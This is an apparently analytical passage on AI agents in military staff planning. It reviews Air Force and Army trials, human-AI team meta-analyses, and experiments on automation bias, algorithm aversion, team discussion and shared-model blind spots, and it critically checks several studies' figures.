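The 2026 trials haven't filled the gap. In May the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, so that one company's software passed its results to another's. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a captain says his team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. The article gives no comparative quality scores, and Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data were still being analysed. The latest DASH, which the Air Force announced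 in September, again included runs with and without the companies' tools. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, praises the results but gives no performance figures.

### More turns in a wargame

The Army's Command and General Staff College tried AI in a wargame on 12 November 2025. Two groups of 16 officers had spent three days planning a joint task force operation in the Indo-Pacific. Williams, Joyce and colleagues report in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* that the groups completed nine turns in under three hours. A turn is one round of action, enemy reaction and counteraction. Teams without AI completed at most two turns in the same time, and many only one.

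The nine turns appear to be the total for both groups, or about four and a half each. That is still more than twice as many as the fastest teams without AI, but the claimed fivefold increase would hold only against the teams that finished a single turn. The paper also equates the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones, because the agent ran hundreds of random variations within each turn. Rolling the dice again on the same moves shows how far luck could change the result, but it doesn't let the enemy try a different reply, which is the main purpose of playing another turn.

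More turns can improve a plan because some problems appear only after several days of simulated fighting. In the sixth turn, the agent identified a coming fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply officers had missed.

But the agent was also the referee, working out who had hit whom, how many ships each side lost and how much fuel remained. If a referee underestimates the enemy, every further turn makes a bad plan look better. The officers had to raise the enemy's lethality because the model had underestimated the density of enemy missile salvos, and they had to stop supply units from moving without orders. Earlier versions of the set-up had sometimes favoured the friendly side.

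The officers checked each result in a 60- to 90-second huddle. The results were typically 800 to 1,200 words long, and reading even 800 words in 90 seconds requires a pace of more than 500 words a minute. Presumably the officers had read them beforehand, divided them up or skimmed.

Williams and colleagues write that the groups with AI identified 40 percent more risks and branches (alternative turns that events might take), but they don't explain how anyone counted them or whether the extra risks were serious. They also write that senior observers found the final plans comparable to those of experienced theatre headquarters, but they don't mention blind scoring or say how the observers rated the other teams' plans. As in the college's mission-analysis experiment, some participants also co-wrote the paper. The wargame is good evidence that officers with an agent can play more turns, but only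 weak evidence that they produce a better plan. It also could not show whether mixed teams plan better than agents alone, because no agent planned alone.

### What civilian experiments found

Researchers outside the armed forces have often compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, whose participants included doctors, students and online crowd workers. MIT Sloan (2024), the researchers' own school, calls it the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question.

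The meta-analysis puts different kinds of score on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

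The average conceals large differences between experiments, and two factors explain part of them.

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better party alone (g) |
|---|---|
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 (not statistically different from zero) |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 |

The relative skill of people and AI mattered more than the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People alone were right 55 percent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People classifying bird pictures were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves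 and when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation directly, and separate evidence is needed to explain why people make poor choices about overriding the AI.

Staff work includes both types of task, since developing a course of action is creation and approving one is a choice among set options. The meta-analysis supports conflicting predictions for DASH 3, because the task was creative but the best tool far outperformed the people. Relative skill had the larger effect, so battle managers who edited that tool's plans might well have left fewer of them viable. This is only a guess, because most of the experiments were nothing like military staff work. About 85 percent of the results came from choices among set options, and a person usually had the final say.

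Vaccaro and colleagues point out that comparing the combination with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as it does for most of a commander's decisions. In those cases, a staff can reasonably adopt an agent if T is greater than H, even if the agent alone would be more accurate. The difference between A and T still matters because it is the accuracy an army gives up to keep human control. In the worked example, this means four fewer correct decisions in every hundred.

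Mixed teams might do better if the person and the AI divide the work. In most of the decision experiments, both answered the whole question, and the person then picked an answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could easily be due to chance. The 101st Airborne brigade divided the work in a similar way, keeping the planning for its officers and giving the writing to AI, but it did not measure whether this produced better plans.

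### How long the findings last

Findings about what a model can't do may go out of date within months, because its developers can change it or give it better data. Ohlund said that a single correction to one company's algorithm after DASH 2 would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90. A commander who rejected that tool in 2026 because of its July 2025 score would be judging a version that may have been replaced. Favourable scores can also go out of date. The 97 percent in DASH 3 came from one version of one tool, using data its maker had prepared, and an update could lower or raise that figure.

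Findings about people usually stay valid longer than findings about agents. An officer's ability to tell good advice from bad depends on her knowledge of the subject, her training and the time she has, and a software update changes none of these directly. Findings about people can still become outdated, because officers learn and a new agent may present its advice in a way that makes errors easier or harder to see.

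The meta-analysis's average of −0.23 depends on how good the AI systems of 2020 to 2023 were, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that the result varied with the type of AI and the year of publication. The meta-analysis also found that people tend to improve on a weaker AI and hold back a stronger one. This tendency probably depends more on human judgement, so it is more likely to hold for today's agents.

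If it does hold, better agents will widen the gap between the agent and the team. In the worked example, an agent that improves from 85 right answers to 95 raises the team's score from 81 to about 84, if the officers catch its wrong answers and spoil its right ones at the same rates as before. The team is then about 11 points behind its agent instead of 4. A headquarters that changes its model would therefore have to measure the team again, even if its officers and their habits stayed the same.

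## When do officers follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

An officer who reviews an agent's work can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. In the example of the 100 questions, the officers let 7 of the agent's 15 wrong answers stand and replaced 12 of its right answers with wrong ones. Psychologists call it automation bias when people tend to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they tend to reject a machine's advice despite knowing that it is at least as good as their own judgement.

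A single mistake doesn't show that an officer relies on an agent too much or too little. If she would get 20 answers in 100 wrong by herself and follows an agent that gets 5 wrong, she will accept those 5 errors, but following the agent is still sensible. Armies want calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. To measure this, a researcher has to observe many decisions and know how accurate both the officer and the agent are.

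*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, sometimes against evidence in plain view. For example, a planner sends tanks over a bridge because it is on the agent's route, although the engineers' report on her desk lists a weight limit too low for tanks. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, nobody checks the fuel at a staging base because the agent that monitors supplies hasn't reported a problem.

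### Why rare errors get through

A more accurate agent makes fewer errors, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Presumably, the drops in accuracy kept reminding users that the machine could fail.

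If an agent makes e errors in every 100 drafts and its reviewers catch a share c of them, the number that get through is

e × (1 − c)

The previous section's calculations about improving agents assumed that officers would keep catching errors at the same rate, which may be too hopeful. In an invented example, an agent makes 10 errors in 100 drafts and the staff catches 80 percent of them, so two get through. A new agent makes only 3, but officers who have read thirty clean drafts in a row begin to skim, and they now catch 20 percent. That lets 2.4 errors through, so the staff is slightly worse off with the better agent. A smaller drop in vigilance would leave the staff better off.

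The errors that remain may also be harder to see. An agent that no longer invents units can still pair a target with an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, as the software in the Air Force's second trial could. According to research summarised in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people are more willing to trust an accurate machine than an inaccurate one. That is reasonable in general, but it doesn't help an officer find the one draft in thirty that is wrong.

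### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers follow wrong advice or reject right advice. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point invited 529 cadets to take part, and 236 completed the survey. They took a median of 12 minutes and received a tiny bonus in the course. The researchers compared the cadets' answers with those of 702 civilians in nine countries who had taken part in the same experiment in 2022. These civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university.

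The task was to use an aircraft's wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape to decide whether it was friendly or hostile.

1. Each person practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether the answer was right.
2. Ten test pictures followed, five easier and five harder. People had 10 or 7 seconds, and something covered part of the aircraft. In some of the harder pictures it hid one of the three features completely.
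3. The person gave a first answer.
4. An adviser offered an opinion. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. In one of the nine conditions no advice came.
5. The person saw the first answer again, and confirmed or changed it.

The computer decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time under every description.

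Kahn and colleagues found that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. When they counted only the trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when the survey described the adviser as well tested, but in only 4.6 percent when the survey said it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a machine (6.5 percent) or a person (6.1 percent) made no significant difference to them. For the civilians, neither the adviser's testing status nor whether it was a machine or a person made a significant difference.

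Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better calibration, and how well an adviser has been tested is certainly a better guide than whether it is a machine. In this experiment, however, the description was worthless, because the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. The cadets had no way of knowing that and believed what they read on the screen. The same habit would serve a staff well if they were reading an honest test report, but it would mislead them if they were reading a sales brochure.

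### Checking the percentages

The experiment's other main result is that cadets and civilians were about equally averse to algorithms. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and civilians did so in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

They write that they counted only trials where the picture was easier and the AI contradicted the person's first answer. A calculation that is not in their paper suggests that the number of trials doesn't fit this description. Each person saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so the 236 cadets should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 AI-advised trials with easier pictures. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in about half of them.

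| Trials with easier pictures | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number with AI advice | 524 | 1,560 |
| Expected number in which the AI contradicts the first answer | 262 | 780 |
| Number reported | 516 | 1,592 |
| Reported cases of following wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Reported cases of rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |

The reported totals are close to the number of all AI-advised trials, and roughly twice the number in which the AI contradicted the person. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it. If their totals include trials in which the AI agreed with the person, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", got the same advice from the AI and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms.

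The size of the aversion figure also suggests this. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, so 229 rejections would mean that they turned down almost nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice pictures correctly. If they did as well in the test, the AI's correct advice confirmed their answer about 200 times. That would leave about 30 real rejections in the roughly 60 trials where correct advice contradicted their answer.

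Fifteen more or fewer trials with correct advice would move that estimate of one in two to about 30 or 75 percent. The paper's appendix doesn't separate out the trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, so readers can't calculate the true rate from the published figures. Those figures also don't establish that cadets are as averse to AI advice as civilians, or that either group rejects good advice more often than it accepts bad advice.

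The results on automation bias are more reliable. Participants can only switch to an answer that differs from their first one, so the wrong advice must have contradicted the initial answer in all 20 cases among officers and all 143 among civilians. The two pairs of percentages also describe the same errors. The officers' 20 errors are 3.9 percent of their 516 trials and 7.8 percent of the roughly 258 trials in which the advice was wrong, which is close to the adjusted 8.3 percent. For the civilians, the same calculation gives an error rate of 18.0 percent when the advice was wrong.

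The explanation for the gap between the groups is less certain. The civilians got only 52 percent of the practice pictures right, hardly better than a coin toss. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so they may have switched because they couldn't recognise the aircraft, not because they had much faith in AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude test of skill.

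The cadets also changed their answers less often than the civilians, whoever advised them. The rates are 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for civilians in the paper's text, but 14 and 23 percent in its summary tables. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the ratio is similar in both. Stubborn people make few errors of commission, but they also miss corrections. Without a sound figure for aversion, it is hard to tell whether the cadets were stubborn or well calibrated.

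### Does knowing about AI help?

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions explains the cadets' performance, although they say they can't prove it. They base this suspicion on the larger study their civilian participants came from. In that study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia.

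They expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it. People who knew a little would think they understood it and trust it too much, a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. People who knew a lot would have seen it both fail and work. The results broadly followed this pattern. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most.

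The cadets should be further along this curve than the civilians, since they scored 0.41 on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, against the civilians' 0.25. Their opinions also fit the theory. They were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the civilians were. Among civilians, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, but among cadets they were outnumbered by 7 points.

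But the West Point experiment itself gives the theory little support. In the adjusted analysis, being a cadet predicted who would resist wrong advice, but knowledge of AI and opinions about it did not. The analysis fitted a straight line, which can miss an effect that rises and then falls. In an experiment with real and synthetic faces, however, described in Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, people who thought well of AI seemed more at risk of being misled by it. The cadets might have done better than the civilians because of their general military training, their motivation or the way West Point selects them. They also took the survey three years later, when AI tools were far more common.

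There are also few people at the expert end of the curve. Only 25 of the 9,000 adults answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The highest scorers in the larger study were therefore mostly people who used AI or had heard a lot about it, and few can have known how it works. A survey taken at one moment also cannot show that a course on AI would move a given officer along the curve.

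Officers with decades of service may differ from 22-year-olds. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war. The descriptions varied randomly in nine ways, including precision, purpose, human control, civilian casualties and regulation. The officers rated their trust after each description on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

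Like the cadets, the officers responded to how the AI's performance was described. Their average trust was 0.59 for technology described as having moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. They also trusted it more when humans kept some control and when international rules governed its use.

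None of the officers in Lushenko's study had to accept or reject any advice. They rated technology that they had read about for a minute or so. Lushenko argues that his findings contradict scholars who say that soldiers defer uncritically to machines, but these ratings can't really show that. A colonel could report moderate trust in a questionnaire and still approve everything the software recommends during a night shift.

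### When people can't check for themselves

The most worrying results come from a task that gave people almost nothing to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments presented to participants as simulated drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinion was random, but participants didn't know this and never learned whether their answers were right.

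In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72 percent of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 54 percent. If they had reversed the same share of answers at random, it would have fallen to about 46 percent, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In the second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

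When the robot agreed with participants, they almost always kept their answer, and their confidence in it rose by an average of 16 percent, although the robot's opinion gave them no information. An officer who asks an agent to confirm her plan could also become more confident in it, and nobody would record an error of judgement unless the plan failed.

By contrast, software-style labels made no detectable difference, for better or worse, to the decisions of Australian cadets who could see the scene for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets 12 videos each. In each video, which lasted about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared near friendly troops, carrying either a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone or a camera. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot, under rules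 that required them to identify hostile intent first. Some videos carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted what they saw enough to ignore the labels. With so few cadets and videos, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Holbrook's participants relied on a fading memory, while the Australian cadets could look at the object in the person's hand. The West Point cadets could compare most of an aircraft with a guide, and they rarely gave way. Confidence seems to be part of the explanation. Holbrook's participants who held out against the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave in. But the experiments also differ in other ways. A robot that speaks its opinion puts more pressure on a person than a label does,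 and Holbrook and colleagues stress that they weren't trying to model real military targeting.

If the ability to check advice matters most, staffs have reason to worry. An intelligence officer who reads a bot's summary of 25,000 drone reports is more like Holbrook's participants than a gunner watching a screen, because she hasn't seen the reports and can open only a few of them before the briefing.

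### When the stakes are high

Two experiments with Israeli military personnel suggest an aversion to algorithmic advice. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and tested how it affected the decisions of 2,015 people. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

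In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for often assuming it without evidence. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

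The study is important for its size and its participants, but approval rates alone can't show who was right. People who approve fewer strikes when a machine recommends them may be rejecting good intelligence, or they may be sensibly cautious about a system they can't question. Comparing human with machine sources would also miss a staff that approves recommendations from both without scrutiny, because that staff would show no preference for the machine while still following a lot of wrong advice.

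Some reluctance to follow a machine's advice may depend on the kind of question involved. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, several participants doubted that software could understand right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. That distrust is a defensible reason to ignore an agent's view on how many civilian deaths a target is worth, but a poor reason to ignore its count of the people in the building.

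Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be as deadly as following its wrong advice. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own mistaken judgement. In the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, by contrast, the automated system was wrong.

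The crew of the *Vincennes* clearly acted against correct data, but it is less clear that algorithm aversion was the reason. They may have read the display and disbelieved it, which would be distrust of the machine, but if they misread it or overlooked it in the confusion, they could still have trusted the machine completely. Kahn and colleagues see the same problem in their own experiment, where a cadet who kept her answer may have distrusted the AI or may have been sure of herself.

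### From a survey to a headquarters

The West Point result is evidence that people in uniform do not always do what a machine tells them. Cadets with a clear picture, a simple question and no superior waiting for the answer usually stood by a correct judgement. However, the finding for cadets rests on just 20 errors, and most of the differences between a headquarters and a 12-minute survey make wrong advice harder to resist.

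The first is time spent with the machine. The cadets saw ten pictures, and the AI had no track record with them. Officers work with an agent for months, and the danger Lyell and Coiera describe comes from long experience with a machine that is nearly always right. The experiment couldn't produce that kind of trust, so it can't show whether cadets would resist it.

An agent's advice also takes a different form from that of the cadets' AI, which used a single word to label an aircraft friendly or hostile. An agent writes pages of fluent prose in which one travel time may be wrong. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that users of language models checked results less and less, and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. These users were not military, but their tools are much closer to what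 staffs now have than the cadets' picture-labelling AI is.

The effects of fatigue and haste are harder to predict. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which time pressure made automation bias more likely, and the officers in the Staff College's wargame had little more than a minute to check each result. But the crew of the *Vincennes* were also under great pressure, and they went against their machine. A tired officer may fall back on whichever answer takes less effort, whether the agent's or the one she already had in mind. None of these experiments varied how tired people were. They also tested individuals, but a staff works as a group, and an agent's early answer may anchor everyone in it.

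Experience could also make officers better or worse at judging advice. A major who has planned ten river crossings will notice a bad bridge that a cadet would miss, but she may also be too sure of herself to accept a correction. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services.

The most important gap in the evidence for staffs is probably how officers respond to omissions. The West Point design could not measure this, because people without advice had no chance to revise their answer. The MA-Bench tests showed that models writing mission analysis briefs fail mainly by leaving things out, so an officer's most common problem with an agent may be a risk or task it never mentioned. Noticing an omission is a different skill from resisting a wrong statement, and cadets who are good at one may be bad at the other.

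Little evidence from real operations is public, and some of it is disputed. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each of Lavender's proposals. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think this is probably wrong and attribute how Israel used the system to the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. *Defense One* found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect the people who use them.

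If commanders set those levels, some wrong decisions that look like automation bias have nothing to do with the officer's psychology. Kahn and colleagues make this point about standard operating procedures, which can require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer ordered to accept every entry on the agent's list that she can't disprove within a minute will forward wrong targets, however well she judges the agent's reliability.

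## How does an agent change discussion within the team?

A staff works out much of its plan in conversation. For example, the intelligence officer expects the enemy to hold a ridge, the supply officer points out that the fuel trucks can't climb it, and the plan changes. The National Academies note that a team's performance depends on how its members coordinate as well as on how each of them performs. An agent that changes what officers say to one another can therefore lead a staff to decide badly, even if every officer judges advice well.

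An agent's first draft can set the terms of the team's discussion, and the agent can sound so expert that people who know better keep quiet. Officers may also talk to it instead of to each other. If every staff section uses the same model, their views may become more alike without anyone noticing.

### The first draft and the expert voice

Anchoring is a psychological effect in which the first figure or proposal people see pulls their later judgements towards it. In a meeting, it can affect everyone at once. Six officers who arrive with six rough ideas for an attack will probably discuss several of them. If an agent's finished plan is already on the screen, they may spend the meeting improving that plan and never mention their own ideas.

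*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame about the US Army's Pacific command, held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The players were taking a course for theatre army staffs. They had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at first, but the team turned to it as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources.

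The team realised this thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that relying on the machine delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The delay looks like anchoring, and the remark shows deference. Teams can anchor on a first draft whoever wrote it, and staffs have long stuck with bad plans written by their own colleagues. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how a team behaved when a person had drafted the flawed plan, so we can't tell from their account how much of the delay the machine caused.

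Officers decide whether to defer to one another partly by reputation and manner. They know which major has run convoys, and they notice when a captain hesitates. An agent writes about fuel, law and artillery in the same confident tone whether it is right or wrong. Suppose it states that a road will carry 60 trucks an hour and gives a paragraph of reasons. A young transport officer thinks from experience that 40 is closer, but she has no document to cite. If she is right but keeps quiet, the staff never learns of her objection.

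### The missing island

In the other War College case, on 1 July 2025, Army strategists on their basic course used Donovan in an exercise on how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither did the students' papers or the model's output. Afterwards the lead facilitator remarked that students had stopped addressing Taiwan in this exercise since it dropped out of the news.

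The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they hadn't simply adopted its advice, but they still didn't notice the omission.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason abductively. Abduction usually means inferring an explanation for what one observes, as when a scout sees fresh ruts and a broken fence and infers that the enemy moved guns in the night. Wilcox and Metcalf use the word more broadly, for inference about problems without precedent. They claim that models trained on existing text lack this ability by design and that prompting cannot make up for it.

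The exercise doesn't support such a strong claim. The students missed Taiwan too, which doesn't show that they are incapable of abduction. GPT-4o's training text must have contained a great deal about the connection between China and Taiwan, so the model failed to mention something familiar, not something unprecedented. A question such as "Which regional interests does this policy leave out?" might have been enough to prompt it, but Wilcox and Metcalf don't say whether anyone asked one. The argument from design would also rule out abduction in people, who learn from past experience too and still think of new explanations.

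The MA-Bench results suggest a weaker claim, that models can make some planning judgements but not reliably. Models met only a third of the requirements that called for one, but a system that couldn't make such judgements at all should have scored close to zero.

Both War College cases are single observations with one system built on a 2024 model, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". The cases show that these things can happen in a staff, but not how often.

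### Talking to the agent instead of to colleagues

Controlled experiments on mixed teams began long before language models. In the US Air Force's synthetic-teammate project, a program took the pilot's role in a simulated three-person drone crew whose members communicated by text. McNeese and colleagues reported in 2018 that these crews did as well on the mission overall as crews with an ordinary human participant as pilot, but processed targets less efficiently. Crews with a trained experimenter as pilot did better than both on most measures. In a related study, the mixed crews volunteered and requested less information than the all-human crews. The program was far cruder than today's agents, so its scores are out of date. But the experiments showed that one artificial member can change how much a whole crew communicates.

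The largest recent experiment suggests that people talk to an agent a lot, but differently from how they talk to a person. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. In the shared workspace, the agent could do everything a human partner could, including chatting, writing, editing and choosing pictures, except submit the finished advertisement.

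| Measure | People with an agent, compared with people with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per worker | 50% more |
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 9 percentage points higher |
| Share of social and emotional messages | 11 percentage points lower |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Quality of text (seven-point scale) | 0.32 points higher |
| Quality of images (seven-point scale) | 0.14 points lower |

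In Ju and Aral's study, people gave the agent instructions and let it do more of the writing. This approach was associated with better results when the partner was an agent, but with fewer advertisements and lower quality when both partners were human. Between humans, social talk was associated with higher output. Ju and Aral didn't assign people to a style of talking, so these associations may not be causal. If they are, an officer who spends all day instructing an agent will need to talk differently to her colleagues.

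The human pairs chose better pictures, and Ju and Aral suggest this was because partners could argue about them. When the researchers ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

Their experiment doesn't show whether officers talk less to one another once an agent joins them, because each person had only one partner and those paired with the agent had no human colleague to talk to.

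Dell'Acqua and colleagues came closer to this question in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble. The participants spent a working day on real product problems, alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist, with or without generative AI. Individuals with AI produced work as good as that of pairs without it. AI also made proposals more balanced, whereas without it researchers leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones.

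A headquarters could welcome both results and still end up with less discussion among its staff. An intelligence officer who can get a respectable supply estimate from an agent has less reason to ask the supply section, and the artillery officer at the Marine Corps college already preferred to consult a model about supplies. But a supply officer knows things that no document contains, such as which trucks are waiting for parts and which unit always asks for twice what it needs.

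*The Cybernetic Teammate* also cites a laboratory study in which the AI did its own task better than people, yet the team did worse because trust fell and coordination broke down. Much seems to depend on how a team uses the software. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) summarises a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing company Gap Inc., in which following a set procedure for drafting with AI in real time was associated with lower-quality documents. Treating the AI as a partner to think with was associated with gains, mostly among the better documents. None of these studies involved military planning, and the experiments at Procter & Gamble and on advertising lasted a day or less, too short to show whether colleagues become more distant over months.

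### Five advisers, one model

A commander who hears the same view from five section chiefs will reasonably feel more confident in it, but how confident she should be depends on whether the chiefs reached it separately. Suppose each chief has a 20 percent chance of missing a certain fault in the plan.

| How the chiefs reach their views | Chance that all five miss the fault |
|---|---|
| Each works independently | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.03% |
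| Half of each chief's misses come from a blind spot in a shared model | About 10% |
| Each passes on the same model's answer | 20% |

In the middle case, the model misses the fault 10 times in 100, and all five chiefs then miss it too. In the other 90, the chiefs err independently and almost never all miss it. Although they share only half of their errors, all five are about 300 times as likely to fail together as independent advisers would be.

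Agreement among advisers is likewise weaker evidence when they all rely on the same model. For example, a commander may ask five advisers whether a bridge will hold. She considers both answers equally likely, and each adviser is right four times in five. If all five independently say yes, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1. If they all repeat the answer of one equally accurate model, the odds are only 4 to 1, though the briefing would sound the same to her.

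Real staffs fall between these extremes because sections give their agents different documents and officers add what they know. The Staff College's mission-analysis experiment was close to the worse extreme because all four of its agents ran on the same model or an equivalent.

Ju and Aral measured this loss of variety. They represented the meaning of each advertisement's text as a list of numbers and calculated its distance from the group average. Texts written with the agent were closer together by about a third of the baseline distance. The writers worked separately, so the most likely reason is that they used the same model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI raised the quality of ideas without narrowing the spread between good and bad ones. The two findings are compatible, because plans can differ in quality even if they all involve an attack from the same side.

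Buying models from several companies adds less variety of advice than one might expect. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models from different companies the same choices in four simulated crises. The models' agreement with one another was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect, and the figure fell only to 0.39 when the researchers added the choices of human students. This doesn't prove that the models share errors, because they may agree on an option that is simply sensible, but they are clearly not independent advisers.

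Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the problem "algorithmic monoculture". They fear that armies will lose the variety of outlook that lets somebody recognise novelty, deception or surprise. They offer no measurements, but their argument is plausible, because a trick that fools one section's agent will probably fool another section's copy of the same agent.

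Peter Layton's RUSI commentary predicts that a bias shared across a mixed team would favour wearing the enemy down over breaking his will by surprise, because software deals best with things it can count, such as losses and ammunition. He suggests that this bias may have contributed to the static fighting in Ukraine from 2023. He calls the idea "conceivable, but unprovable", and minefields and drones are a simpler explanation.

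### Advice on escalation

A shared bias would be most dangerous in a crisis, when a staff must advise whether to threaten, strike or hold back. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in a fictional confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Each model simulated whole teams and their discussions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

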